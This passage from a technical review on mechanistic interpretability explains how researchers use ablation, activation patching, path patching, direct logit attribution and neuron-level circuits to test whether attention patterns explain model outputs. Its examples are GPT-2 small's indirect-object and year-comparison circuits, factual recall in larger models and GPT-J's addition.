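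A third option, resample ablation, replaces the component's value with its value from another prompt. The model really produces this value, but it carries information from the other prompt. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that the result varied substantially with the prompt they drew from, so they used 15 prompts for each test.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) shows that an ablation doesn't always remove information. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 when a statement is true and 3 when it is false, so the neutral value is 4. Setting the activation to zero puts it on the false side, four times as far from neutral as a real false statement would. If the statement was false, zero ablation strengthens the correct signal instead of removing it. Replacing the activation with its mean is roughly neutral on average, but not for every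 pair of prompts. The same arithmetic applies to a head's output along any one direction.

### Breaking an answer and restoring it

Activation patching copies a value from one run into another, in either direction. Suppose the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Copying a head's output from the corrupted run into the clean run tests whether the head's clean output is necessary for the answer "Paris". Copying the clean output into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore "Paris". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls the first test noising and the second denoising.

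The two tests can disagree when heads work together. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, explains this with logic gates. Suppose that two heads contribute to an answer:

| Test | Either head is enough (OR) | Both heads are needed (AND) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt one head in the clean run | The answer survives | The answer breaks |
| Restore one head in the corrupted run | The answer returns | The answer stays wrong |

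A researcher who only tests necessity would wrongly conclude that neither head matters in an OR gate, and one who only tests sufficiency would conclude the same in an AND gate. Sufficiency is also weaker than the word suggests, because the rest of the model is still there to use the restored value.

### Direct and total effects

McGrath and colleagues distinguish the total effect of a change from its direct effect. The total effect is how much the logits change when all later components react to it. The direct effect is how much they change when every other component keeps its original output. Only components at the final position can have a direct effect, since information from other positions has to pass through an attention head first.

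Researchers often want the effect of one component on another, such as an early head's effect on a later head's query. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching for this:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an alternative prompt, and store the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the early head's output taken from the alternative prompt and all other heads frozen at their original outputs. Record the query that the later head would now compute.
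3. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only that query, and let everything after it react.

The change in the logit difference shows how much the early head affects the output through that query. If the researchers record the final residual stream instead of a query, they measure the head's effect on the logits, excluding any effect that passes through other heads. This is slightly broader than McGrath and colleagues' direct effect because it includes effects that pass through the MLPs.

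### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

Wang and colleagues applied these methods to a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name on 99.3% of such prompts. The average logit difference was 3.56.

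Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They first patched the path from each head at the final position to the output, substituting activations from prompts with three random names. Only a few heads had a large effect. Three of these, which they called name movers, pushed the output strongly towards "Mary". The name movers' average attention weight on "Mary" was 0.59.

The attention weight alone doesn't show that these heads copy the name, so Wang and colleagues tested for copying separately. They took the vector at a name, passed it through a head's OV circuit and the unembedding matrix, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest logits. This happened more than 95% of the time for each name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

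Two other heads, called negative name movers, attended to names in much the same way but lowered the logit of the name they attended to. On an attention map, they would look like further evidence that the model output "Mary" because it attended to "Mary", although they made that answer less likely.

Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attended to "Mary" and not "John". They patched paths into the name movers' queries and found four heads with a large effect. When they patched all four together, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". Wang and colleagues called the four heads S-inhibition heads because they steer attention away from S, the subject of the second clause.

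The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the signals by patching in the heads' outputs from altered prompts. With both signals intact, the logit difference was 3.55. Inverting the name signal reduced it to 1.77, and inverting the position signal reduced it to −0.99, which means the model gave "John" the higher logit. Inverting both reduced it to −3.16. These results are much better evidence than the attention pattern alone that the answer depends on where the name movers attend.

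The signal about position comes from heads that detect the repetition. Altering it in their outputs had at least 88% of the effect of altering it in the S-inhibition heads. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Where they attend | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | From the word after the first "John" back to "John" | Mark that word as following "John" |
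| Duplicate token heads | 3 | From the second "John" to the first | Signal the repetition and its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | From the second "John" to the word after the first | Send a similar signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | From the last word to the second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | From the last word to "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
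| Negative name movers | 2 | From the last word to "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 8 | From the last word to one or both names | Mostly take over when the name movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, and they did not intervene on the MLPs when they traced these paths. They also built every prompt from a small set of templates.

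### The backup heads

If the name movers write the answer, removing them should greatly reduce the logit difference. When Wang and colleagues removed all three, it fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. The researchers selected the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the removal and called them backup name movers. Four of these behave much like the name movers, while the others attend to both names or mainly to "John".

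Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the takeover on their own set of IOI prompts. Removing the name movers reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the name movers but froze the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' reaction had been preventing a larger drop.

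This is a difficult case for the third premise. In the ordinary run, the name movers attended to "Mary", copied the name and had a large direct effect on the logits, yet the model would have given the same answer without them. Similarly, the driver who took the north bridge would still have got to work if it had been closed. McGrath and colleagues raise the question of which components are responsible in such cases and suggest that philosophical work on actual causation may help.

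An explanation of how the model produced its answer can therefore cite the name movers, but removing them may not stop the model from giving that answer.

### How much of the damage models repair

Self-repair, in which later components make up for an ablated one, also occurs in other models and tasks. McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter language model while it completed 1,209 factual prompts. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, where later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. If one of these layers had contributed 2.0 to the logit of the right answer, removing it would lower that logit by only about 0.6.

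Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text, in models from several families. They defined self-repair as

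self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Later components sometimes overcompensated, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. A head that is 60% repaired on average, for example, may be repaired much more or much less for any particular answer.

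### Where the repair comes from

Some self-repair comes from the normalisation step before the unembedding and involves no other head or MLP. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the residual stream vector, so the model divides it by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, though they consider the figure a rough guide.

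Another part of self-repair comes from components that were partly cancelling the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that small sets of neurons in the last MLP often behave like this, with different neurons involved on different prompts. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

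Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have one, and that it is this kind of opposition. They studied four models that had to judge whether a statement was true. They changed an important neuron's signal in steps, rather than deleting the neuron, and measured how later components responded. A backup that switches on when the signal is lost should do nothing at first and then respond suddenly. The measured response was close to a straight line, which suggests that the later components were responding to the signal all along.

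Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components, of which 68 responded reliably. Of these, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. They also applied the method to the IOI circuit, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, all of them opposing the signal. They conclude that ablation removes opposition that was already there rather than activating a backup. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, although the two studies measured different things.

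The main experiments cover only one kind of question and a one-word answer, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights were linked to words about truth or falsity. Results from another model suggest that opposition is only part of the explanation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. These heads fetch information from earlier in the text. The backup heads contributed more, while heads that suppress copying gradually stopped suppressing it. Cutting only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to the backups did not reproduce the backups' response, so they must have been reacting to something that reached them indirectly.

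The meaning of a small ablation effect depends on what compensated for the missing head. If a later neuron had been cancelling most of the head's contribution, the head's net contribution was already small before the ablation, and the ablation measured it correctly. But if a backup component replaced the head's contribution, the head may have supplied most of the answer in the ordinary run, and the ablation would greatly understate its role.

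### Why a null result is weak evidence

McGrath and colleagues illustrate the problem with two small models. In both, a component x copies the input u, and the output is y = x + f, where f is a later component. In the first model, f = −x, so the output is always zero. In the second, f is zero while x equals u and becomes u if x is set to zero, so the output is u in both cases. Setting x to zero therefore doesn't change the output of either model, even though x supplies the second model's whole output in an ordinary run.

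The backup is just as hard to spot. Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. The two components differ only once the main component is removed, so Gong and colleagues measure how much a head's ablation effect grows when other heads are already missing.

The method had a 94% chance of ranking a known IOI backup head above a head that is not a backup, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. But it requires already knowing which heads to remove, so it can't discover a circuit from scratch.

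Null results are also common. Kadem and Zheng describe a 2019 study by Paul Michel and colleagues that ablated BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most contributed little. Some of these heads may be redundant, so the result doesn't show that most heads do nothing. In the IOI task, Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

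Ablating a head can also have no effect because the replacement value, such as a mean taken over the wrong prompts, preserves the information that researchers meant to remove. Before ruling out the head, researchers should measure its direct effect, try another replacement value and repeat the ablation with later heads frozen.

Rushing and Nanda are less worried about the search for circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest. An important head usually still stands out after partial repair, and mistakes are more likely with borderline heads. They also warn that positive results can mislead, since an ablation can create a combination of activations that no input would produce, and the model may then fail for reasons unrelated to what the head does.

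### When a patch creates its own path

A component's output carries many features at once, so replacing all of it is crude. Researchers often patch only a subspace of the output, such as a single direction meant to represent one feature. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can change the answer as predicted even when the model doesn't normally use that direction.

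Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units. The first and third copy the input and the second is always zero. The output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

so the network returns its input through the third unit. An input of 1 gives hidden values of (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1. Now suppose that a researcher patches from an input of 5 along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

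The patch works perfectly without changing the third unit. The first unit differs between the inputs but can't affect the output. The second unit never varies, although changing it would affect the output. Patching along the combination of these two units uses the variation in the first to activate the second.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the IOI task. They trained a direction in the layer 8 MLP, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, to carry information about the position of the names. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this MLP. The test was whether patching would shift the model towards the wrong name:

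| What they patched | Share of logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |

If the trained direction had worked as a real MLP feature should, removing its inert part would have made little difference. It did make little difference for a direction trained in the residual stream, which removed 140.7% of the logit difference as trained and 127.5% without its inert part.

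In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They apply the same check to the toy network's third unit, which Makelov and colleagues accept as the true path. Part of that direction is inert too, because a change in the third unit can be offset by a change in the second. With the inert part removed, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct explanation fails the check. Wu and colleagues also regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find any relevant structure.

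Their point about the toy network is sound, and Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the distinction between its paths is artificial. The flip rate is weaker evidence because several components in GPT-2 share the job, so one could matter without reversing the answer on its own. Removing nearly half of the logit difference is also a large effect.

The first row of the table gives the best reason for suspicion. Copying the whole MLP activation also copies the trained direction, yet it did not move the model towards the wrong name. So the 46.7% doesn't measure what the MLP contributes in an ordinary run. Researchers who edit one feature in a head's queries or keys could run into the same problem. Swapping the whole query or key would be a useful comparison.

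### Replacing attention patterns with programs

Most of these experiments test whether a pattern is necessary. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tested whether a simple description of a head's pattern is sufficient to replace it. They showed a language model examples of where a head attended in short, simple stories and asked it to write a Python program that predicts the pattern from the text alone. One program might predict attention to the previous word, for instance, and another to the first token. They did this for all 1,664 heads in four models, then chose the best program for each head from the whole collection.

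The overlap between the program's predicted pattern and the real one is the sum of the smaller weight at each position divided by the sum of the larger. If the real weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the program predicts 0.6 and 0.4, the overlap is (0.6 + 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. The mean overlap was 69% for GPT-2 small, 74% for TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. An overlap of 69% means the program puts about 18% of the weight in the wrong place. The paper's appendix gives lower means of 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. BERT, which reads in both directions, was harder to predict.

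Hayes and colleagues then replaced the models' attention patterns with programs, starting with the heads that the programs matched best. Replacing 25% of the heads increased perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by as little as 16%. On multiple-choice questions, the models did about as well as before with 30% to 40% of their heads replaced.

The strength of this result depends on the controls. In one control, each head received a program from the wrong category, and perplexity rose by more than 1,000% by the time 5% to 10% of heads had received one. The categories overlapped, so some of these programs may have been nearly right, and the control may understate how much a wrong program raises perplexity.

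In the other control, Hayes and colleagues set the heads' outputs to zero, which did much less damage than the wrong programs. This is probably because many of the best-matched heads attend mostly to the first token and add very little. A wrong program makes such a head attend to ordinary words, and its OV circuit then writes unwanted content throughout the text. Beating the wrong programs is therefore easy, so zeroing the outputs is the more demanding comparison.

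The programs' advantage over deletion was smaller. In GPT-2 and the Llama model, the programs gave lower perplexity at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two methods were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave nearly the same results until about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's had been replaced or deleted. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the heads they replaced first were largely attention sinks that could be removed with little effect. The heads replaced later are better evidence for the programs because deleting them did more harm.

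A program that substitutes for a head's attention pattern replaces only the attention weights. The head's original OV circuit still determines what the head writes, and the original MLPs still process the result. For example, a program could reproduce a name mover head's attention to "Mary", but the model's own weights would still have to turn the vector at that position into a higher logit for the name.

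## Steps carried out in the MLPs and the residual stream

Attention heads move information from one position to another, and MLPs do much of the computing that turns it into an answer. The fourth premise of the inference from pattern to output is that no important step is missing. This premise fails if the explanation leaves out an important step that an MLP carries out.

Suppose a small model reads two digits and answers "yes" or "no". At the last position, a head gives each digit a weight of 0.5. Each digit's transformed vector has ten entries, one for each digit from 0 to 9, with a 1 in that digit's entry and zeros elsewhere. For the digits 4 and 6, the head writes 0.5 in entry 4 and 0.5 in entry 6.

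An MLP could use this output to check whether the digits add up to at least 10. It would multiply each entry by twice its digit and add the results, which gives the sum S, and then compute

ReLU(S − 9) − ReLU(S − 10)

The result is 1 if S is at least 10 and 0 otherwise. A different MLP could use the same output to check whether the digits are equal. It would have one neuron for each digit d, computing ReLU(h_d − 0.5), where h_d is the entry for d. Each neuron is active only if both digits are d.

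| Digits | "Sum at least 10" | "Digits equal" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | Yes | No |
| 3 and 3 | No | Yes |
| 5 and 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 and 7 | No | No |

The two models have the same attention pattern on every input, and even the same OV circuit, so an attention map can't show which rule a model follows. For the inputs 5 and 5, saying that the model attended to both digits correctly describes the routing but doesn't identify the rule that produced the answer.

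*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) reports that in GPT-2 small, certain first-layer heads with stable attention patterns in effect write a summary of the surrounding text. Neurons in the first layer's MLP then use this summary to detect particular properties of the text. One neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English, but this distinction isn't visible in the heads' attention patterns.

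### How models recall facts

Models also need to compute when they recall facts about people, because a full name carries information that its parts do not. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball. Suppose a model gave every first name and surname a score and answered "basketball" whenever the two scores had a positive sum. If both players pass this test, their four scores also have a positive sum, so at least one of "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" must pass too. Adding up information from the two tokens is therefore not enough to pick out only the real players. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how early MLPs look up the combination of tokens in an athlete's name and map it to a sport.

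In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. They then restored one internal value from a run without noise and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned.

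Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

Meng and colleagues then restored the subject's vector while keeping the MLPs at that position frozen at their noisy outputs. Restoring the vector in the lowest layers now had little effect, but restoring it in higher layers still worked. This suggests that the MLPs in between carry out a necessary step. Freezing the attention outputs instead did not produce a similar contrast between lower and higher layers. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject, and that attention later copies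 the result to the last position.

The second part of this account is too simple, according to Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". They first used attention knockout to block attention from the last position to the subject in a range of middle to upper layers, which reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. So the answer does depend on attention to the subject, and an attention map that showed this would be right about the routing.

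To find out what the subject's position held by then, Geva and colleagues multiplied the vector at the subject's last token by the unembedding matrix and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They then measured the share of the 50 that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share was close to 50% in the upper layers. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP outputs cut it by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs in the same way cut it by less than 30%. The MLPs had added most of the subject's attributes before the last position read them.

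In 68.2% of the prompts, the model's final answer was then the top token in the output of at least one attention layer, while it ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector. The attention layers had therefore selected the answer, such as "Apple", from many other associations. They did this partly through facts stored in their own weights. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL, a head's OV circuit mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer.

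An attention map would not show the MLPs that added the attributes or the OV circuits that selected one. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that the projections onto the vocabulary are only approximate, especially in early layers. The knockouts can also miss information that reaches another position before the blocked layers.

The roles of attention layers and MLPs also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs to factual recall at the subject's last token. Researchers therefore can't assume that a step missing from the attention patterns happens in an MLP.

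Recall usually can't be traced to a single layer either. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested which layers have to process the subject. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they processed the subject's vector only in selected layers and filled in the skipped layers from a run about Bill Gates. They then searched for a set of layers that still produced "German" but failed to if any layer was dropped.

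These sets had an average length of 5.91 in Llama 3.1 8B and 7.97 in Qwen3 8B, counting the embedding as a step. A third of the sets in Llama and 79% in Qwen skipped at least one layer. For more than 80% of the facts in each model, Hochman and colleagues also found a second set of layers that worked, usually longer and ending deeper in the model. They don't know whether the model uses these alternatives in an ordinary run. Each layer contains both attention and an MLP, so the experiment can't separate their contributions.

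Meng and colleagues edited facts in GPT-2 XL by changing the weights of a single MLP layer, and the model gave the new answer to 99.8% of the questions in one test. This success may not mean that the layer stored the fact, because Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits often work best in layers other than the ones causal tracing picks out. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds when it changes a step the model needs, wherever the fact is stored, which may explain the mismatch.

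### Comparing years

The separation between routing and computing is clearer when the model has to compare numbers. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which it should continue with a number above 32. They scored it by subtracting the total probability of invalid end years from that of valid ones, and the model averaged 81.7%.

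They then used path patching, replacing the last two digits of the start year with "01". When a component that normally favours years after 1732 receives this input, it favours years after 1701, including many invalid ones. The important components were a few attention heads and the last four MLPs (8 to 11).

At the last position, these heads attend to "32". An attention map would correctly suggest that the model uses the start year. But when Hanna and colleagues multiplied the heads' outputs by the unembedding matrix, the token with the highest score was "32", which is a wrong answer. The MLPs use the number from the heads to do the comparison. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years above 32, and MLP 11 mainly raises those of roughly the first 50 years after it.

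To test this account, Hanna and colleagues gave the real prompt only to the connections in their circuit and the "01" prompt to everything else. The model still scored 72.7%. When they did the reverse, the score dropped to −36.6%.

MLP 10 needs several neurons to do the comparison. Each neuron raises the scores of some years and lowers others in a fixed proportion, and its activation only scales that effect, but which years should be raised depends on the start year. Together, the ten most important neurons roughly compute "greater than".

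The same circuit also causes mistakes. When a prompt gives the year something ended and asks when it started, the answer should be an earlier year, but GPT-2 small uses the same circuit and predicts a later one. Its heads retrieve the right number, so checking only whether the model attended to the relevant year would not reveal the error.

### Adding two numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J adds two numbers from 0 to 99, which it does correctly 80.5% of the time. They found that the model represents a number a partly as a position on a line and partly as angles on four circles:

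a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The circle with T = 10 tracks the last digit, because the angle returns to its starting point every ten steps. Together the nine values form what Kantamneni and Tegmark call a helix. They found the closest fit of this form to the vector at the first number and patched that fit into a run with a different first number. This raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the original vector.

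Adding numbers on a circle means adding their angles. With T = 10, the number 7 has an angle of 252° and 5 has an angle of 180°. The angles add up to 432°, which is the same as 72°, the angle for 2, and 2 is the last digit of 7 + 5 = 12.

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J carries out the addition in steps:

1. Heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two numbers to the last position.
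2. MLPs 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, with some help from a few heads.
3. MLPs 19 to 27 and a few late heads turn this helix into logits for the answer.

An attention map of the first step would show the last position attending to both numbers, but this pattern would be equally consistent with subtraction or multiplication. The maps of five of the late heads would be even more misleading, because these heads attend to the last position itself. The token there is part of the prompt's wording, but earlier MLPs have already put the sum in that position's vector.

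Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching at the last position to find the MLPs' role. Patching 11 of the 28 MLPs produced 95% of the effect of patching all of them. They then separated direct from total effects. MLPs 14 to 18 mostly affected later components, and the later MLPs had larger direct effects on the logits.

Part of the computation is still missing from this explanation. One way to add two angles is the identity

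cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b)

A head with a fixed pattern can add cos(a) to cos(b) but can't multiply them, which is a reason to expect MLPs to do the multiplication. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J uses trigonometric identities that involve such products. They know roughly where the model computes the sum, but they couldn't isolate the multiplication, so they don't know exactly how the model does it.

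### What the residual stream hides

The residual stream carries information between all these steps, and attention maps omit much of this flow. Information already at the last position can reach a later MLP or the logits without passing through an attention head. In the year comparison, MLP 11 relies mostly on the three MLPs before it. This computation happens at a single position, so no attention map shows it.

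Information can also stay at a position until a later layer uses it. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch on problems such as finding c given "a=4+6, d=a+5, c=1+d". The arithmetic was modulo 23, so numbers wrapped around to 0 after 22. The model solved every test problem of up to five steps, the longest in its training data, and 99% of those with six.

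Activation patching suggested that the model stores each result at the end of its step and uses it in later layers for the next step. To check what the model stored, Lin and colleagues changed the numbers in the first two steps, in some cases keeping d at 15 and in others changing it. When d stayed the same, copying activations from the altered run had little effect from the third step onwards. The model also failed completely when each position could read only within its own step, and recovered when positions could also read the previous step.

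Attention is important here because it carries each result forward, but the attention map may label a position with a comma or the number 5 when the vector there holds 15. The model learned this method only when the training problems listed their steps in order.

A head can also push strongly towards an answer that the model doesn't give, because an MLP can cancel the head's contribution. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes MLP neurons that suppress the factual signal in the residual stream. Switching them off improved factual recall by 8 percentage points. For "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", attention made "moon" the leading prediction, and part of the MLP then shifted the prediction away from it. Ablating the whole mechanism these neurons belong to made the model slightly worse at predicting text in general, so they are not simply a defect.

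An MLP can also weaken the preference for one name over another without adding anything along the direction that separates them, because normalisation divides by the length of the whole vector. Suppose that the vector at the last position has a length of 3 and gives "Sally" a lead of 2.0 over "Mary". An MLP then adds a vector of length 4, at right angles both to the existing vector and to the direction that separates the two names. The new length is 5, since 3² + 4² = 5². Normalisation divides by 5 instead of 3, so the lead falls to 1.2.

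### Direct logit attribution

Researchers often rank components by direct logit attribution, which measures how much each one adds to the logits at the final position. If a component writes the vector o, its score for "Sally" over "Mary" is

(o / s) · (u_Sally − u_Mary)

where s is the normalisation factor from the run and each u is the unembedding vector for that name. Unlike an attention weight, the score shows which answer a component favoured. It also covers MLPs, and it takes only one run of the model.

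But it measures only direct effects. In the normalisation example, the MLP gets a score of zero because its vector has no component along the direction between the names, although removing it would raise the lead from 1.2 to 2.0. The method also gives no credit to components that build something for others to use. Hanna and colleagues measured the two kinds of effect separately in the year comparison, by patching each MLP's connection to the logits and then its connections to later MLPs:

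| MLP | Drop in performance, direct path | Drop in performance, paths through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 8 has the smallest direct effect of the three MLPs but the largest indirect effect. When projected onto the vocabulary, its output mostly highlights the start year, so it does not look like a comparison.

The problem is worse for factual recall, because the MLPs that Meng et al. and Geva et al. identified work at the subject's position and have no direct effect on the answer. Direct logit attribution would therefore credit the heads that extract "Apple" but not the MLPs that made the extraction possible.

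A low score is thus weak evidence that a component did nothing. Comparing the score with the component's total effect is more useful. If the total effect is much larger, the component probably acted through later components, and the next step is to find out which ones.

### Circuits made of individual neurons

Knowing that MLP 10 matters doesn't show what it computes, because an MLP is a large unit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for smaller units without training a transcoder or a sparse autoencoder. They used single neurons, though many researchers had assumed that circuits made of them would be too large to be useful.

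Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong quantity, the MLP's output after the matrix W_out has mixed the neurons' activations. Measuring each neuron's activation before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. This is probably because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons, rather than the entries of the output vector, natural units of the computation.

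To rank neurons, they used a method called RelP:

score of neuron v = (v on the prompt − v on the altered prompt) × ∂m/∂v

Here m is the logit difference, and the derivative shows how strongly m responds to the neuron. RelP computes this derivative after replacing the nonlinear parts of the model with linear ones that match them on the given prompt. The score includes indirect effects through later neurons, which direct logit attribution leaves out.

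Arora and colleagues mainly tested subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". When they replaced the activations of all but about 200 neurons with their averages, the model kept nearly all of this preference. Replacing those 200 neurons' activations instead removed nearly all of it.

In a second test, Arora and colleagues traced a fact through individual neurons. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, which requires going from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The method found 257 neurons with high scores. The researchers picked out 23 whose descriptions, written by a language model, were particularly meaningful, and sorted them into six groups. For example, one group represented Texas, and another promoted the names of capitals.

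Scaling the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. This is good evidence for an intermediate step that an attention map could not show, because the map only has columns for tokens in the prompt, and "Texas" is not one of those tokens.

The result is less complete than it looks in a diagram of six groups, because it leaves out more than 200 of the neurons and Arora and colleagues chose the rest by hand. Adding the connections makes a circuit much harder to read. In the agreement task, preserving just over 80% of the behaviour took about 100,000 connections between neurons. RelP also freezes the attention weights, so, like most attribution graphs, it can't show why the heads attended where they did.

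### Transcoders and the model's own neurons

If single neurons work this well, it is unclear what transcoders add. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested transcoders against MLPs that keep only the most active neurons at each position, typically about 50 per layer. It treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features. To assess accuracy, it measured how closely each substitute reproduces the MLP's output and how much the model's predictions change when the substitute replaces the MLP.

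Simply deleting the other neurons worked badly on both measures. In Gemma 3 4B, the error in the MLP's output was larger than if the substitute had always given the average output. Adding a single linear map, trained to correct the remaining neurons' output, kept the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did. The transcoders were still much better at reproducing the MLP's output.

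So transcoders appear to use part of their capacity on details that barely affect the model's predictions. The change in predictions seems the more relevant measure for explaining an answer, but it doesn't show that the substitute works the same way as the original. Neurons have an advantage here because they are part of the original model, although the trained correction is not.

Many transcoder features were also close copies of neurons. The paper calls a feature a neuron feature if the directions it reads from and writes to both closely match those of a single neuron. The paper covers 13 publicly available transcoders. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features accounted for 57.9% to 82.8% of feature activations, with the highest share in the largest model.

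The remaining features varied much more when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start. They also poorly reproduced how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input. A feature that appears in only some training runs may still describe something real, but it is weaker evidence of a step in the model's computation.

Transcoders were much better than neurons at representing specific two-token phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases tested, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself, while neurons almost never did. Neuron features were also much less common in early layers, and their weaker activations were harder to interpret than those of transcoder features. The model's own neurons seem the better starting point for studying a late step such as choosing a capital, but a transcoder may find features that no single neuron represents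 in an early step such as recognising a name made of several tokens.

### When routing is most of the work

An attention map comes closest to explaining an answer when the model only has to copy the answer from the prompt. In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers attend to "Mary" and their OV circuits raise that name's logit. No later component has to turn the name into something else, so a map that highlights "Mary", together with a check of the OV circuits, explains nearly all of how the model outputs the name.

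The heads in the year comparison attend to "32" and write "32", just as a name mover attends to "Mary" and writes "Mary". Unlike "Mary", however, "32" is not the model's answer. If a head's output favours something other than the final answer, a later component must have changed the result.

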